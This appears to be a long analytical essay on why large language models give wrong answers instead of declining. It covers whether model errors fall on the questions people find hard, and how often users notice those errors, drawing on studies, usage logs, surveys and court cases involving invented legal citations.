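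The same errors make user scrutiny a weaker safeguard, though. Users can save effort by checking only the answers to hard questions, but this works only if the model is reliable on easy ones. The researchers give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92". A user who has seen it handle the long sums has little reason to check the short one, although she could do it in her head. If she has to check every answer, she loses much of the time the model was supposed to save.

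### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Tuned models gave more correct answers than base models, but also many more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4.

Suppose a base model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and gives no usable answer to the other 50. A tuned version gets 55 right and 43 wrong, and avoids two. It is much more accurate, but its user has 43 errors to find instead of 20. The researchers track this change by the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. In this invented example, that share rises from 29% to 96%. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, told *Nature* that answering nearly everything means "more correct, but also more incorrect", according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely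 to admit they don't have all the answers*.

The paired models point to tuning as the cause. With the same pretraining, the tuned versions avoided answering much less often and gave wrong answers much more often. Human raters can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned BLOOM models learned from examples of many tasks with instructions, without human feedback. Teaching a model to produce something that looks like an answer may be enough to cause the change. Model size contributed too. Base models trained with more computing power gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones.

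The study counts any output that isn't an answer as avoidant. Base models often produced nonsense, so much of the avoidance that disappeared with tuning was nonsense rather than an admission of ignorance. When tuned models did avoid a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know, which is an improvement, but they did so too rarely to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Both kinds of avoidance help users because neither is likely to be mistaken for an answer.

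A model could still protect its users by declining mostly on the questions it is likely to get wrong. The researchers found only a few weak correlations between avoidance and difficulty. As questions got harder, wrong answers nearly always increased faster than avoidant ones. There was therefore no level of difficulty at which consistent success or consistent avoidance made errors unlikely.

### Which errors people caught

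In the second human study, participants saw a question with a model's answer and marked the answer correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said that they were unsure. An error went undetected when a participant marked a wrong answer correct. Participants recognised the hard questions but did not make good use of their sense of difficulty. They did not reject more answers as questions got harder, even though the models were wrong more often.

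If this pattern holds throughout, people catch a smaller share of the errors as questions get harder. In an invented example, 20 of 100 answers to easy questions are wrong and people reject 15 answers, so they catch at most 75% of the errors. If 60 of 100 answers to hard questions are wrong and people again reject 15, they catch at most 25%. The argument depends only on errors increasing while rejections do not.

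The share of errors that people missed is less clear. Engadget, reporting on *Nature*'s news story about the study, gives a typical range of 10 to 40 percent of wrong answers. The paper describes its measure as the frequency of undetected errors among answers that did not avoid the question, a total that could include correct answers. If it does, the paper's curves would combine the model's error rate with the participants' miss rate, and participants would have missed a larger share of the wrong answers than the curves suggest.

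Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which the model rarely erred and people rarely accepted its errors. The researchers suggest this is because these two sets are generally easy to check. A person can redo a short sum in seconds, and anagrams like "carthorse" are far easier to check than to solve. But a sum of two 20-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. To check an answer about the largest city near Altea, a person has to know or look up which towns lie within the given distance and how many people live in each.

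People probably don't ask chatbots for many anagrams or short sums, as Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objects in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of reactions from outside experts. He adds that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly difficult for language models, so error rates on more typical questions might be lower. The text transformations are closer to ordinary use, but the study found no safe region for them either.

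Experts would presumably have caught more of the science errors than these participants did. This is a minor weakness, because the claim is about people who ask about things they don't know. A greater weakness is that the difficulty scores are averages, so they don't distinguish a participant who knew the towns around Altea from one who had never heard of it.

The setting differed from ordinary use in two ways that may partly cancel out. Participants knew their task was to judge answers, so they were probably more alert to errors than someone who just wants an answer. But nothing in their own lives depended on the answers, which may have made them less careful.

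### Evidence from newer models

Science Media Centre Spain also quotes Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid, who points out that *Nature* received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons in steps before it answers, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they left out reasoning models and models that can use tools. A chatbot that uses a calculator for addition, for example, should make few errors.

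Zhou and colleagues also published examples of failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Anyone can catch this error by counting the letters, because "mummy" has three m's and "myyum" has two. On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

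The researchers call these examples anecdotal. They picked pairs in which a model solved a hard problem and failed an easy one, which shows that such failures occur but not how often. The Polytechnic University of Valencia's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), went further, announcing that the researchers had found the same problems in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Haya Coll's test was just as informal, so neither settles whether reasoning models have the same pattern of errors.

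Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study, including the human judgments, with models from 2025 or 2026, but more recent work covers parts of it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rewrote well-known puzzles so that the solution became trivial. Recent models did very well on the originals but tended to fail on the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. Reasoning models therefore still made errors on easy questions, at least on questions designed to expose them.

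Models also remained sensitive to wording. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models were steadier than base models when the wording changed, although some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a decline of 18.3% for GPT-5, the most reliable model it tested, when prompts varied in subtle ways. So a user who has checked one answer can't be sure that a slightly different request will go equally well.

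The loss of avoidance looks less permanent. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested small open models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Llama-3-8B declined 11% of the questions it should have declined, and Qwen3.5-9B declined 92%. But Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered only 48% of the questions it should have answered and declined fewer than 6% of them, so it presumably answered most of the rest incorrectly.

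Yael Moros-Daval, a researcher on the 2024 study, is trying to restore avoidance where it would help users most. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025), she proposes estimating a model's confidence in each answer and replacing the answer with "I don't know" when the estimate falls below a threshold such as 80%. By the earlier formula, that threshold suits a penalty of four points for a wrong answer. She wants the rule to account for question difficulty, so that on easy questions users get either a correct answer or "I don't know".

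The method needs a good estimate of confidence, and asking the model how hard a question is may not provide one. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the hardest tasks, but among the rest, their ratings barely correlated with their success.

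## Do models fail on the questions people find hard?

Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by asking people how hard the questions looked, and the newest model they tested dates from 2023. Other researchers have since compared people and models on word puzzles, quizzes, exams and software tasks, in one case with a model from July 2026. Some found a strong relation between what people find hard and what models find hard, and others found almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured human difficulty and which models they tested.

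### The same questions for people and models

One Dutch word puzzle gives three clues: a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the surname of the coach Dick Advocaat, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for a lawyer. In *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors gave 200 such puzzles to 25 models and had three native speakers attempt each one. People solved 54% on average. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did about as well, solving 59%.

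GPT-4.1 also tended to fail where people failed. It solved 79% of the puzzles that all three people had solved, 69% of those that two had solved, 50% of those that one had solved, and 31% of those that nobody had solved. Most of the other models also did better on puzzles that more people had solved, though the pattern was less regular for the small models. Familiarity seems to be part of the reason, since both people and models did better when the answer was a common word in Dutch news text. This fits the idea that facts that are rare in text are hard for both.

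The *New York Times* puzzle Spelling Bee depends less on knowledge. Players see seven letters and list as many words as they can make from them, using one required letter in every word. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared models with 10,000 players on each of 58 puzzles. It measured a word's difficulty for people by their success rate, and found a rank correlation of between 0.28 and 0.42 with how often models missed the word. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

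These correlations are modest, with some large exceptions. About 91% of players found "data", but 94% of the model runs missed it. Models also missed "papa", "ammo" and "illicit" nearly every time, perhaps because they assign low probability to words with repeated letters when those words appear outside a sentence. But 30 of the 39 model configurations were versions of Qwen3, the best of which found only about 23% of the words, so the averages mostly describe weak models. Players could also use hints, which may have raised their scores.

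GPT-5-mini, the best model in the study, found about 68% of the words, and it found words in the easiest quarter 2.5 times as often as words in the hardest quarter. Even if it found all of the easiest words, it must have missed at least 60% of the hardest. So most of what people find easy was easy for GPT-5-mini too, despite the example of "data". A missed word is also less dangerous than a wrong answer, because the user doesn't act on it.

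Quiz questions show more clearly what can make a question harder for models but not for people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) used 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. GPT-4o got 3.4% wrong when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% wrong when it had no Wikipedia entry. For people, the difference was barely more than a percentage point. Models also did comparatively badly when the answer was a number, but people did only slightly worse on these questions than on the others. One such question, how many of the 50 US states have a coastline, requires going through a list.

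A user would probably not notice that either kind of question was harder for the model. A quick search would also be less likely to show whether an answer with no Wikipedia entry was correct. Measuring how hard questions are for people may therefore miss part of the problem, because a question can be no harder than usual for them to answer but still take longer to check.

Sugiura and colleagues found that, overall, models tended to make more errors on questions that more people got wrong. But in half of their settings, models had their highest error rate on questions that only 20% to 40% of people got wrong. The human error rates are hard to interpret because players compete to press a buzzer and may get an easy question wrong by answering before they have seen all of it.

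### Ratings, school grades and the length of the text

Human success rates take a lot of work to collect, so many researchers use a more easily obtained substitute to represent human difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared several such substitutes with models' results on six sets of test questions. The results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores, and covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models per set.

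They measured difficulty for models with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that model j gets question i right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. The model's chance of success depends only on the difference between them. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 12% when ability is two units below. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed right and wrong answers.

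This puts weak and strong models on one scale and works even when some answers are missing. When every model has answered every question, though, the Rasch model ranks questions in much the same order as a count of the models that failed each one. It also assumes that, apart from chance, the same questions are hard for every model. So β measures a question's difficulty for the whole group and can be a poor predictor of which questions any one model will fail.

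Kordi and colleagues found that most of their substitutes for human difficulty had little relation to β. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of solution steps correlated with β at 0.49 in a set of simpler word problems but at −0.08 in the competition set. In MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models (−0.28). For school science questions, school grade and expert ratings had weak positive correlations with β.

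They conclude that what is difficult for models differs from what people consider hard, so a developer who wants to sort training examples by difficulty for a model should not rely on school grades. The evidence is good for that purpose but much weaker for judging difficulty concordance, because none of these measures counts how many people got a question right. A school grade reflects when pupils usually learn something, and a long answer may only take longer to write. The measures also did not consistently agree with one another, so they can't all be good measures of human difficulty.

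Difficulty ratings predicted model accuracy somewhat better in mathematics. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 2,000 hard problems, each with a difficulty level from a scale designed for human competitions. The models' average accuracy at each level tended to fall as the level rose, with a reported correlation of −0.52. But the paper's coefficients are consistent with a comparison of just ten levels, and a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance with so few points.

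Across the 2,000 problems in *RIDE*, the correlation between a problem's rated difficulty and the share of models that failed it is 0.34. It is also 0.34 when item response theory replaces the simple count of failures. Chance can't plausibly explain the correlation across so many problems, but it is modest. The ratings also may not be human judgments, since language models can apply the scale too.

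### Comparing whole tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured a task's difficulty by how long it took skilled people. It timed people on tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, then gave the same tasks to models. The best models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. The logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success between tasks.

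METR fits a curve like the one in the Rasch model, with human time taking the place of estimated difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−b(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's ability is h, its *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula measures a task's difficulty only by how long people take, so the good fit is evidence that human time predicts where models fail.

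However, a long task isn't always hard for people. Typing up 500 receipts takes all day, but nearly anyone can do it. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time, even if every step is simple. METR's results are therefore stronger evidence that models fail more on tasks that take more work than that they fail more on tasks requiring knowledge ordinary users lack. The amount of work may matter just as much to someone who has to check the result.

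*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared the average scores of people and nine language models on whole sets of questions, for tasks such as naming the emotion in a message or ranking search results. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52. With so few data points the estimate is imprecise, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8.

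Even a high correlation here would be weak evidence about individual errors. Two people could each score 70% on a quiz without missing any of the same questions. Bad answer keys can also make the same tasks look hard for both people and models. One message in the emotion task read "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", and people often disagreed about the right label for such messages. A model that gives a sensible label and loses a point hasn't made an error that a user needs to catch. El Assadi and colleagues also treat low human scores as a possible sign of a badly designed task. The human scores came from only one or two people per task, on 20 to 50 examples.

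### Predicting what people find hard

A model that answers a question correctly might still be able to predict that students will find it hard, as a good teacher can. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* with questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the SAT college admission test and Cambridge English reading tests. They gave each model a question with its correct answer, asked how difficult it was, and compared the reply with difficulty values from tests on real students. The average correlation was 0.28 across all models, 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

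These figures are about prediction and shouldn't count as evidence that models make errors on easy questions. The same goes for studies of automatic essay scoring, which often report how closely a model's marks agree with a teacher's. Close agreement suggests the model could help with marking, but it doesn't show which exam questions the model itself would get wrong.

Li, Chen and colleagues also had the models take the exams and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them. These estimates were even more weakly related to human difficulty than the models' predictions were. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. This is the strongest evidence against difficulty concordance in any of these comparisons, because the human values come from large numbers of real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students per question for the licensing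 exam.

Like the ratings for the economics exam, these models' difficulty ratings did not show where the models were weak. They were close to useless for predicting which questions the models would get wrong.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Measure of human difficulty | Relation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| van Noord and Voors | Success of three people per puzzle | Clear for most models |
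| Tuck and Verma | Success of 10,000 players | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Sugiura and colleagues | Success in a buzzer game | Positive but irregular |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Results of real students | Weak |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Ratings on a competition scale | 0.34 for single problems |
| Kordi and colleagues | School grade, ratings, length, steps | −0.28 to 0.56 |
| METR | Time that skilled people need | Strong |
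| El Assadi and colleagues | Average score on a whole task | 0.52 |

*Numbers are rank correlations, with signs chosen so that a positive value means that people and models find the same things hard.*

The results depend partly on how studies measure human difficulty. Text length and school grade predict model errors worst. Three of the four studies that counted human successes found at least a modest relation between human difficulty and model errors. The choice of measure can't explain the whole pattern, because the exam results also come from people's real successes and failures.

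Even a rough relation between human time and model success is easy to see in METR's tasks, because the longest take people thousands of times as long as the shortest. The questions on an exam are usually meant for students at about the same level. Within that narrow range, small differences in wording or topic can hide a relation that would be obvious between a spelling test and a medical exam. Chatbot users ask questions that vary widely in difficulty, so comparisons within a single exam may understate how well human difficulty predicts model success on their questions.

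Whether models fail on the questions people find hard also depends on why people find them hard. Standard medical knowledge, which fills many textbooks, is hard for people but often easy for models, whereas an obscure name is hard for both. Questions about the letters in a word can be easy for people but hard for models. For example, a player can see that "papa" uses only p and a, but models often fail to think of it. No single correlation can describe all of these cases, and a user who asks mainly about medicine may see a different pattern from one who asks about local history.

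Finally, a correlation is a poor summary of the errors of a very weak or very strong model. Suppose a model gets five questions out of 100 wrong, and they are exactly the five that people find hardest. Its errors could not be more concentrated, yet the rank correlation between human difficulty and model failure is only 0.38, because the model does equally well on the other 95. If e is the model's error rate and no two questions are equally hard for people, the highest possible correlation is about

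√(3e(1 − e))

which is 0.87 when the model fails half the questions and 0.38 when it fails 5%. A weak correlation for a strong model is thus compatible with errors that fall almost entirely on hard questions. Combining many models, as item response theory does, partly avoids this limit, but then the weak models in the group have a large influence on the result. The exam comparison may suffer from both problems, since its models ranged from Llama2-7B to GPT-5.

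For studying undetected errors, the error rate at each level of difficulty is more useful than any correlation. The formula for the undetected share also requires that rate.

### The errors that strong models still make

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, solved 88.8% of the Dutch puzzles when it could reason at length, far more than any of the three people did. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three had missed.

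The table compares its errors with those of three weaker models. The middle columns pair each person's result on a puzzle with a model's result on the same puzzle to show how often the model was wrong when the person had failed or solved it.

| Model | Error rate, all puzzles | On puzzles a person failed | On puzzles a person solved | Share of errors on the 43 puzzles nobody solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
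| Fietje 2 Instruct | 93% | 95% | 92% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 52% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41% | 55% | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 17% | 6% | 53% |

*Calculated from the accuracy that van Noord and Voors report for puzzles with zero, one, two and three correct human answers. The 43 puzzles are 21.5% of the total.*

Fietje, a small Dutch model, failed nearly every puzzle, so its errors were spread almost evenly across them. GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer errors, but they were more concentrated on the puzzles people failed. It was almost three times as likely to be wrong on a puzzle a given person had failed as on one that person had solved. About 71% of its errors fell on puzzles the person had failed, although people failed only 46% of puzzles.

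This also helps to reconcile the Dutch results with Zhou and colleagues' observation that GPT-4 improved mainly on harder questions. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the error rate fell by 41 percentage points on the puzzles nobody had solved and by 16 points on those everyone had solved. But the 16-point drop removed 78% of the errors on the easy puzzles, while the 41-point drop removed 60% of the errors on the hard ones, so the remaining errors were more concentrated on the hard puzzles.

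A puzzle that nobody solved may still be within the ability of ordinary people. If 30% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, three chosen at random would all fail about a third of the time. Some of the 43 puzzles are probably like this. Van Noord and Voors also removed puzzles with obscure clues, so the test contains few questions that only a specialist could answer and can't measure how often the model fails on them.

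In one run through the puzzles, 25 of the model's answers were truly wrong or missing, and 13 of those fitted two of the three clues. For the puzzle about the coach, *kardinaal* would be such an answer, since it can be a drink and a profession. Someone who follows football would see the mistake, but someone who doesn't know any coaches could easily accept it. The best human solver left 47 puzzles blank, more than half of the ones they failed. The model returned no answer only seven times, when it ran out of space to reason.

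GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 4.7% of the time on puzzles that all three people had solved, and these failures made up 12% of its errors. When it answered immediately, without reasoning first, it got 30% of all the puzzles wrong, including 13% of those that all three people had solved. A user who chooses a faster setting may therefore get more errors on questions she could have answered herself.

For this one kind of puzzle, most of the remaining errors occur where the individual user would also have failed, but a substantial minority do not. Whether this holds more widely is uncertain. The tests with trivial versions of famous puzzles were designed to find mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate what share of a model's errors in ordinary use are simple ones. The Spelling Bee study includes people's success rates but no model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best current models would quite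 possibly find "data" every time. My best guess is that as models have improved, their factual errors have become more concentrated on obscure matters, while their slips on simple tasks have become rarer but follow no comparable pattern.

All these comparisons also use only questions with known answers, so they leave out requests that nobody can score, such as requests for personal advice.

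## What people ask chatbots, and which errors they notice

Researchers chose the puzzles and exam questions in these comparisons, but users choose their own questions. Someone who mostly asks about things she understands can catch many of a model's errors, whichever questions it gets wrong. The claim of selective consultation is that people instead ask more often about what they can't answer themselves. The companies that run chatbots have the most data on this, because they store the conversations.

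### A million conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, but none of them read the messages. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. On a set of public conversations, the model's categories largely matched those chosen by human readers.

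The researchers classed about 49% of the messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing". Someone who is asking wants information or advice ("Who was president after Lincoln?"). Someone who is doing wants a piece of work, such as a more formal version of an email. Someone who is expressing shares a feeling or an opinion and requests nothing. In messages about paid work, doing was more common than asking (56% to 35%).

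Requests for information rose from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while writing requests fell from 36% to 24%. The total number of messages grew more than fivefold, so people sent over eight times as many requests for information and over three times as many for writing. Another 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. A person who wants to learn something usually doesn't know it yet, so these messages are the clearest sign of selective consultation in the data.

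Writing requests are evidence that users can often check what a chatbot gives them. About two thirds of these requests ask ChatGPT to change text the user supplied. At the mid-2025 share of writing requests, that is roughly 16% of all messages. A woman who wants her cover letter shortened knows which degrees she has, and will see at once if the new version adds one. Many of the other writing requests are for personal messages, which users can also judge.

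But the two thirds also include translations and summaries. The woman with the Spanish letter supplied the text, so her request would count as a change to her own text even though she can't judge the result. Someone who asks for a summary of a report she hasn't read can check it only by reading the report. Editing and critique are the most common kind of writing request, so the objection still holds, but for less than two thirds of the writing.

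Logs also don't record what the user knew. The question about Lincoln's successor could come from a pupil who doesn't know the answer or from a teacher checking her own quiz. And because logs leave out the questions people had but didn't ask, OpenAI can't compare the questions people ask with all the questions that come up, which it would need to do to measure how selectively they consult the model. Suppose half of someone's messages are about subjects she finds hard. If only a tenth of the questions in her life are hard, she asks the model a much larger share of her hard questions than of her easy ones, but if nine tenths are hard, she asks it a larger share of the easy ones.

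At work, educated users in highly paid professions are relatively more likely to use chatbots to ask questions. They know more about their fields than most people, so a large share of questions isn't in itself a sign of ignorance, though they may be asking about the parts of the job they know least.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that asking messages got better ratings than doing messages, both from users directly and from a program that estimates user satisfaction. The answers may have been better. But the ratings would look the same if people noticed a clumsy email immediately and rarely noticed a wrong fact, so we can't conclude from them that factual answers were more accurate.

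### Asking when unsure of oneself

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 people in the United States plan a staff retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in planning it themselves and their confidence in an AI system's help. They then wrote a plan and could press a button for advice from GPT-4. Everyone who asked for advice on an event got essentially the same text, so skill at writing prompts made no difference. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

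Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. They were more likely to ask when they had less confidence in themselves (B = −1.68) and when they had more confidence in the AI (B = 1.64). These coefficients give the change in the log odds of asking for each standard deviation of confidence. One standard deviation less self-confidence therefore multiplies the odds by

e^1.68 ≈ 5.4

This means that a woman who would otherwise ask 80% of the time would ask about 96% of the time when she is one standard deviation less sure of herself, and about 43% of the time when she is one standard deviation more sure.

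The worked example used invented rates. The user took 70% of her hard questions and 10% of her easy ones to the model, and missed 75% of its errors. With the two rates above, 96% and 43%, she would miss 67%. If she asked the model everything, she would miss 58%. Selective consultation therefore has a weaker effect when asking is so easy that people do it most of the time, because many of the easy questions go to the model too.

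The experiment measured how confident people felt, which may not match what they knew. Among participants who declined advice, the more confident ones wrote slightly more complete plans, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no relation. It's therefore unclear whether people felt less sure about the events they knew less about. Much of the evidence also comes from comparing different people, while selective consultation is mainly about the same person asking about some events and not others. Only 58 of the 200 participants did that, since 126 asked for advice every time and 16 never did.

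If people learned that chatbots are unreliable on obscure subjects, they might ask about them less, which would weaken selective consultation where models fail most. But they would first have to notice the errors. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned some of 300 participants to receive advice. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who use a chatbot may therefore come to trust it more without learning where it fails.

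Users may also overlook what a chatbot leaves out. In the first study, the researchers had secretly removed an important step from the advice on each event. Only 15% of the plans written with advice contained that step, compared with 30% of those written without it. Participants chose whether to take advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their confidence did not explain the gap. Most people forgot the step even without advice, so this is a weaker test than experiments with deliberately wrong answers. Plans written with advice still covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, about twice as many as the others, as scored by GPT-4.

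### Other reasons for asking

People also ask chatbots for advice for reasons that have little to do with ignorance. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, interviewed seven people who used chatbots heavily for work and private decisions. One, a doctoral student who thought he had poor social awareness, consulted it selectively, asking for help with gifts and with what to bring to a party. But others wanted confirmation of a choice they had nearly made, such as one about clothes or housing. One man asked ChatGPT about impulse purchases instead of asking his friends, because he knew it would help him justify buying things.

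Some tasks bored participants. One doctoral student handed his course assignments to a chatbot to save his energy for research, and accepted that the results would be worse. In cases like this, participants used what the model gave them without checking further.

People who don't check a chatbot's answers miss errors they could easily have caught. If much everyday use is like this, people miss a large share of the errors on easy questions too. More errors then go undetected overall, but they are less concentrated on what people find hard. Seven interviews can't show how common this habit is, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose people who used chatbots for many different tasks.

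Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, surveyed 776 online panel members in February 2025 and found that 88% used language models for everyday learning. This is consistent with selective consultation, though people who join online panels are probably keener on new technology than most. The main reasons for not learning this way included distrust of the models' accuracy, so some of the people most worried about errors don't ask at all.

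Younger users seem to check least. Terzimehić and colleagues cite a survey of 395 students by Sublime and Renna, in which two thirds of those aged 13 to 16 used language models but only 20% revised the output. Among older students the share rose to as much as 50%. Even those who revise may not be checking, since a pupil can reword a wrong answer without noticing that it's wrong. The ChatGPT study excluded users who gave an age under 18, so it leaves out the group that seems to check least.

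Answers about health are often credence goods. Someone who asks "does ice reduce pimples?", an example from Chatterji and colleagues, may never learn whether the answer was right.

### Errors that users describe

A few researchers have collected users' accounts of errors they noticed. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had observed. Most of the subjects the students mentioned were related to their degree, such as programming, mathematics and electrical engineering. About a quarter of the comments concerned general information or specific topics they didn't know well.

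This doesn't mean that models fail mostly on engineering. Suppose the students receive ten wrong answers about engineering and ten about everything else, and catch six of the first ten but only two of the others. Three quarters of the errors they can describe will be about engineering. The share would be the same if they received 15 wrong answers about engineering and five about other things, and caught 40% of each. The first case supports the claim that people miss more errors outside their own subject, while in the second they miss the same share everywhere. Engineering students presumably ask a lot of engineering questions, so the truth could easily be a mix of both.

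The students also explained how they recognised a hallucination. Just over half of the useful comments described judging the answer by how it looked, most often because it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. One student said they could spot such answers "even though you don't know how to solve it", which is plausible when the answer is absurd. Someone who can't calculate the voltage in a phone charger may still know that 40,000 volts is wrong, but that rough knowledge would not help them notice 9 volts in place of 5.

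Other students treated long, vague or unsourced answers as suspicious. They could spot these signs without knowing the subject, but a wrong answer can also be short, precise and full of references. Nearly a quarter of the comments about particular kinds of hallucination were about sources that were wrong or did not exist.

The remaining comments on detection described verifying the answer. Most of these students compared it with lecture slides, books or other sources, or ran the code. About 30% of the comments on verification described going back to the same model, e.g. by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. Repeating the question exposes guesses that change each time, but not stable errors such as those DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated when it lacked a contract's definitions. Two students admitted they couldn't identify hallucinations at all.

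One student received code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but didn't work. Someone who can't program could have noticed this too, because the device would have done nothing or the wrong thing. Other faults don't stop a program from running. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a command that should delete a database's inactive accounts but deletes every account, because it lacks the condition limiting it to inactive ones. A programmer would probably spot the missing condition quickly, but a shop owner building her customer database with a chatbot might find out only when her customers could no longer log in.

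Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote that example for a controlled test, but they also studied corrections that users typed in real conversations. Slightly under half of the corrections pointed to a fault that would matter to anyone who asked the same question. The others were often matters of taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The researchers then had two models revise 1,000 of the criticised answers, with and without the user's correction.

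Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the correction and in 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%. So users can notice real faults that a model fails to repair by itself. The exact gains are uncertain because the automated scores for the revisions agreed only weakly with human annotators' judgments on the real conversations.

A correction appears in a collection of chatbot conversations only if the user noticed a problem and wrote about it. Many people who spot a wrong answer probably close the window or search elsewhere. When a user misses an error, the conversation may look just like a successful one.

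### Errors that courts describe

In court, other people examine what the user submits. An opposing lawyer has reason to look for faults in a brief, and the judge may look up the decisions it cites. The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on material an AI system had invented. This is usually a citation of a case that doesn't exist. The database also includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged.

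Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases when it downloaded the database on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 cases in the United States, and lawyers for 587 (39%). In June, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) had put the split at about 60% to 40%. The classification seems fairly reliable, since Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, set aside only three of 117 American lawyer cases, two because the parties had represented themselves and one because it was a duplicate.

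The 587 lawyers don't fit a simple version of the claim, because the law is their own subject. But The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin's explanation that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a cited case exists is to look it up. This is quick for a lawyer with access to a legal database. Most of these lawyers could have found the errors, and had a professional duty to verify their filings, but didn't check carefully enough or at all.

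The same article describes a Louisiana lawyer who had already been warned. He wrote a brief with the chatbot Claude, and a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course on using AI.

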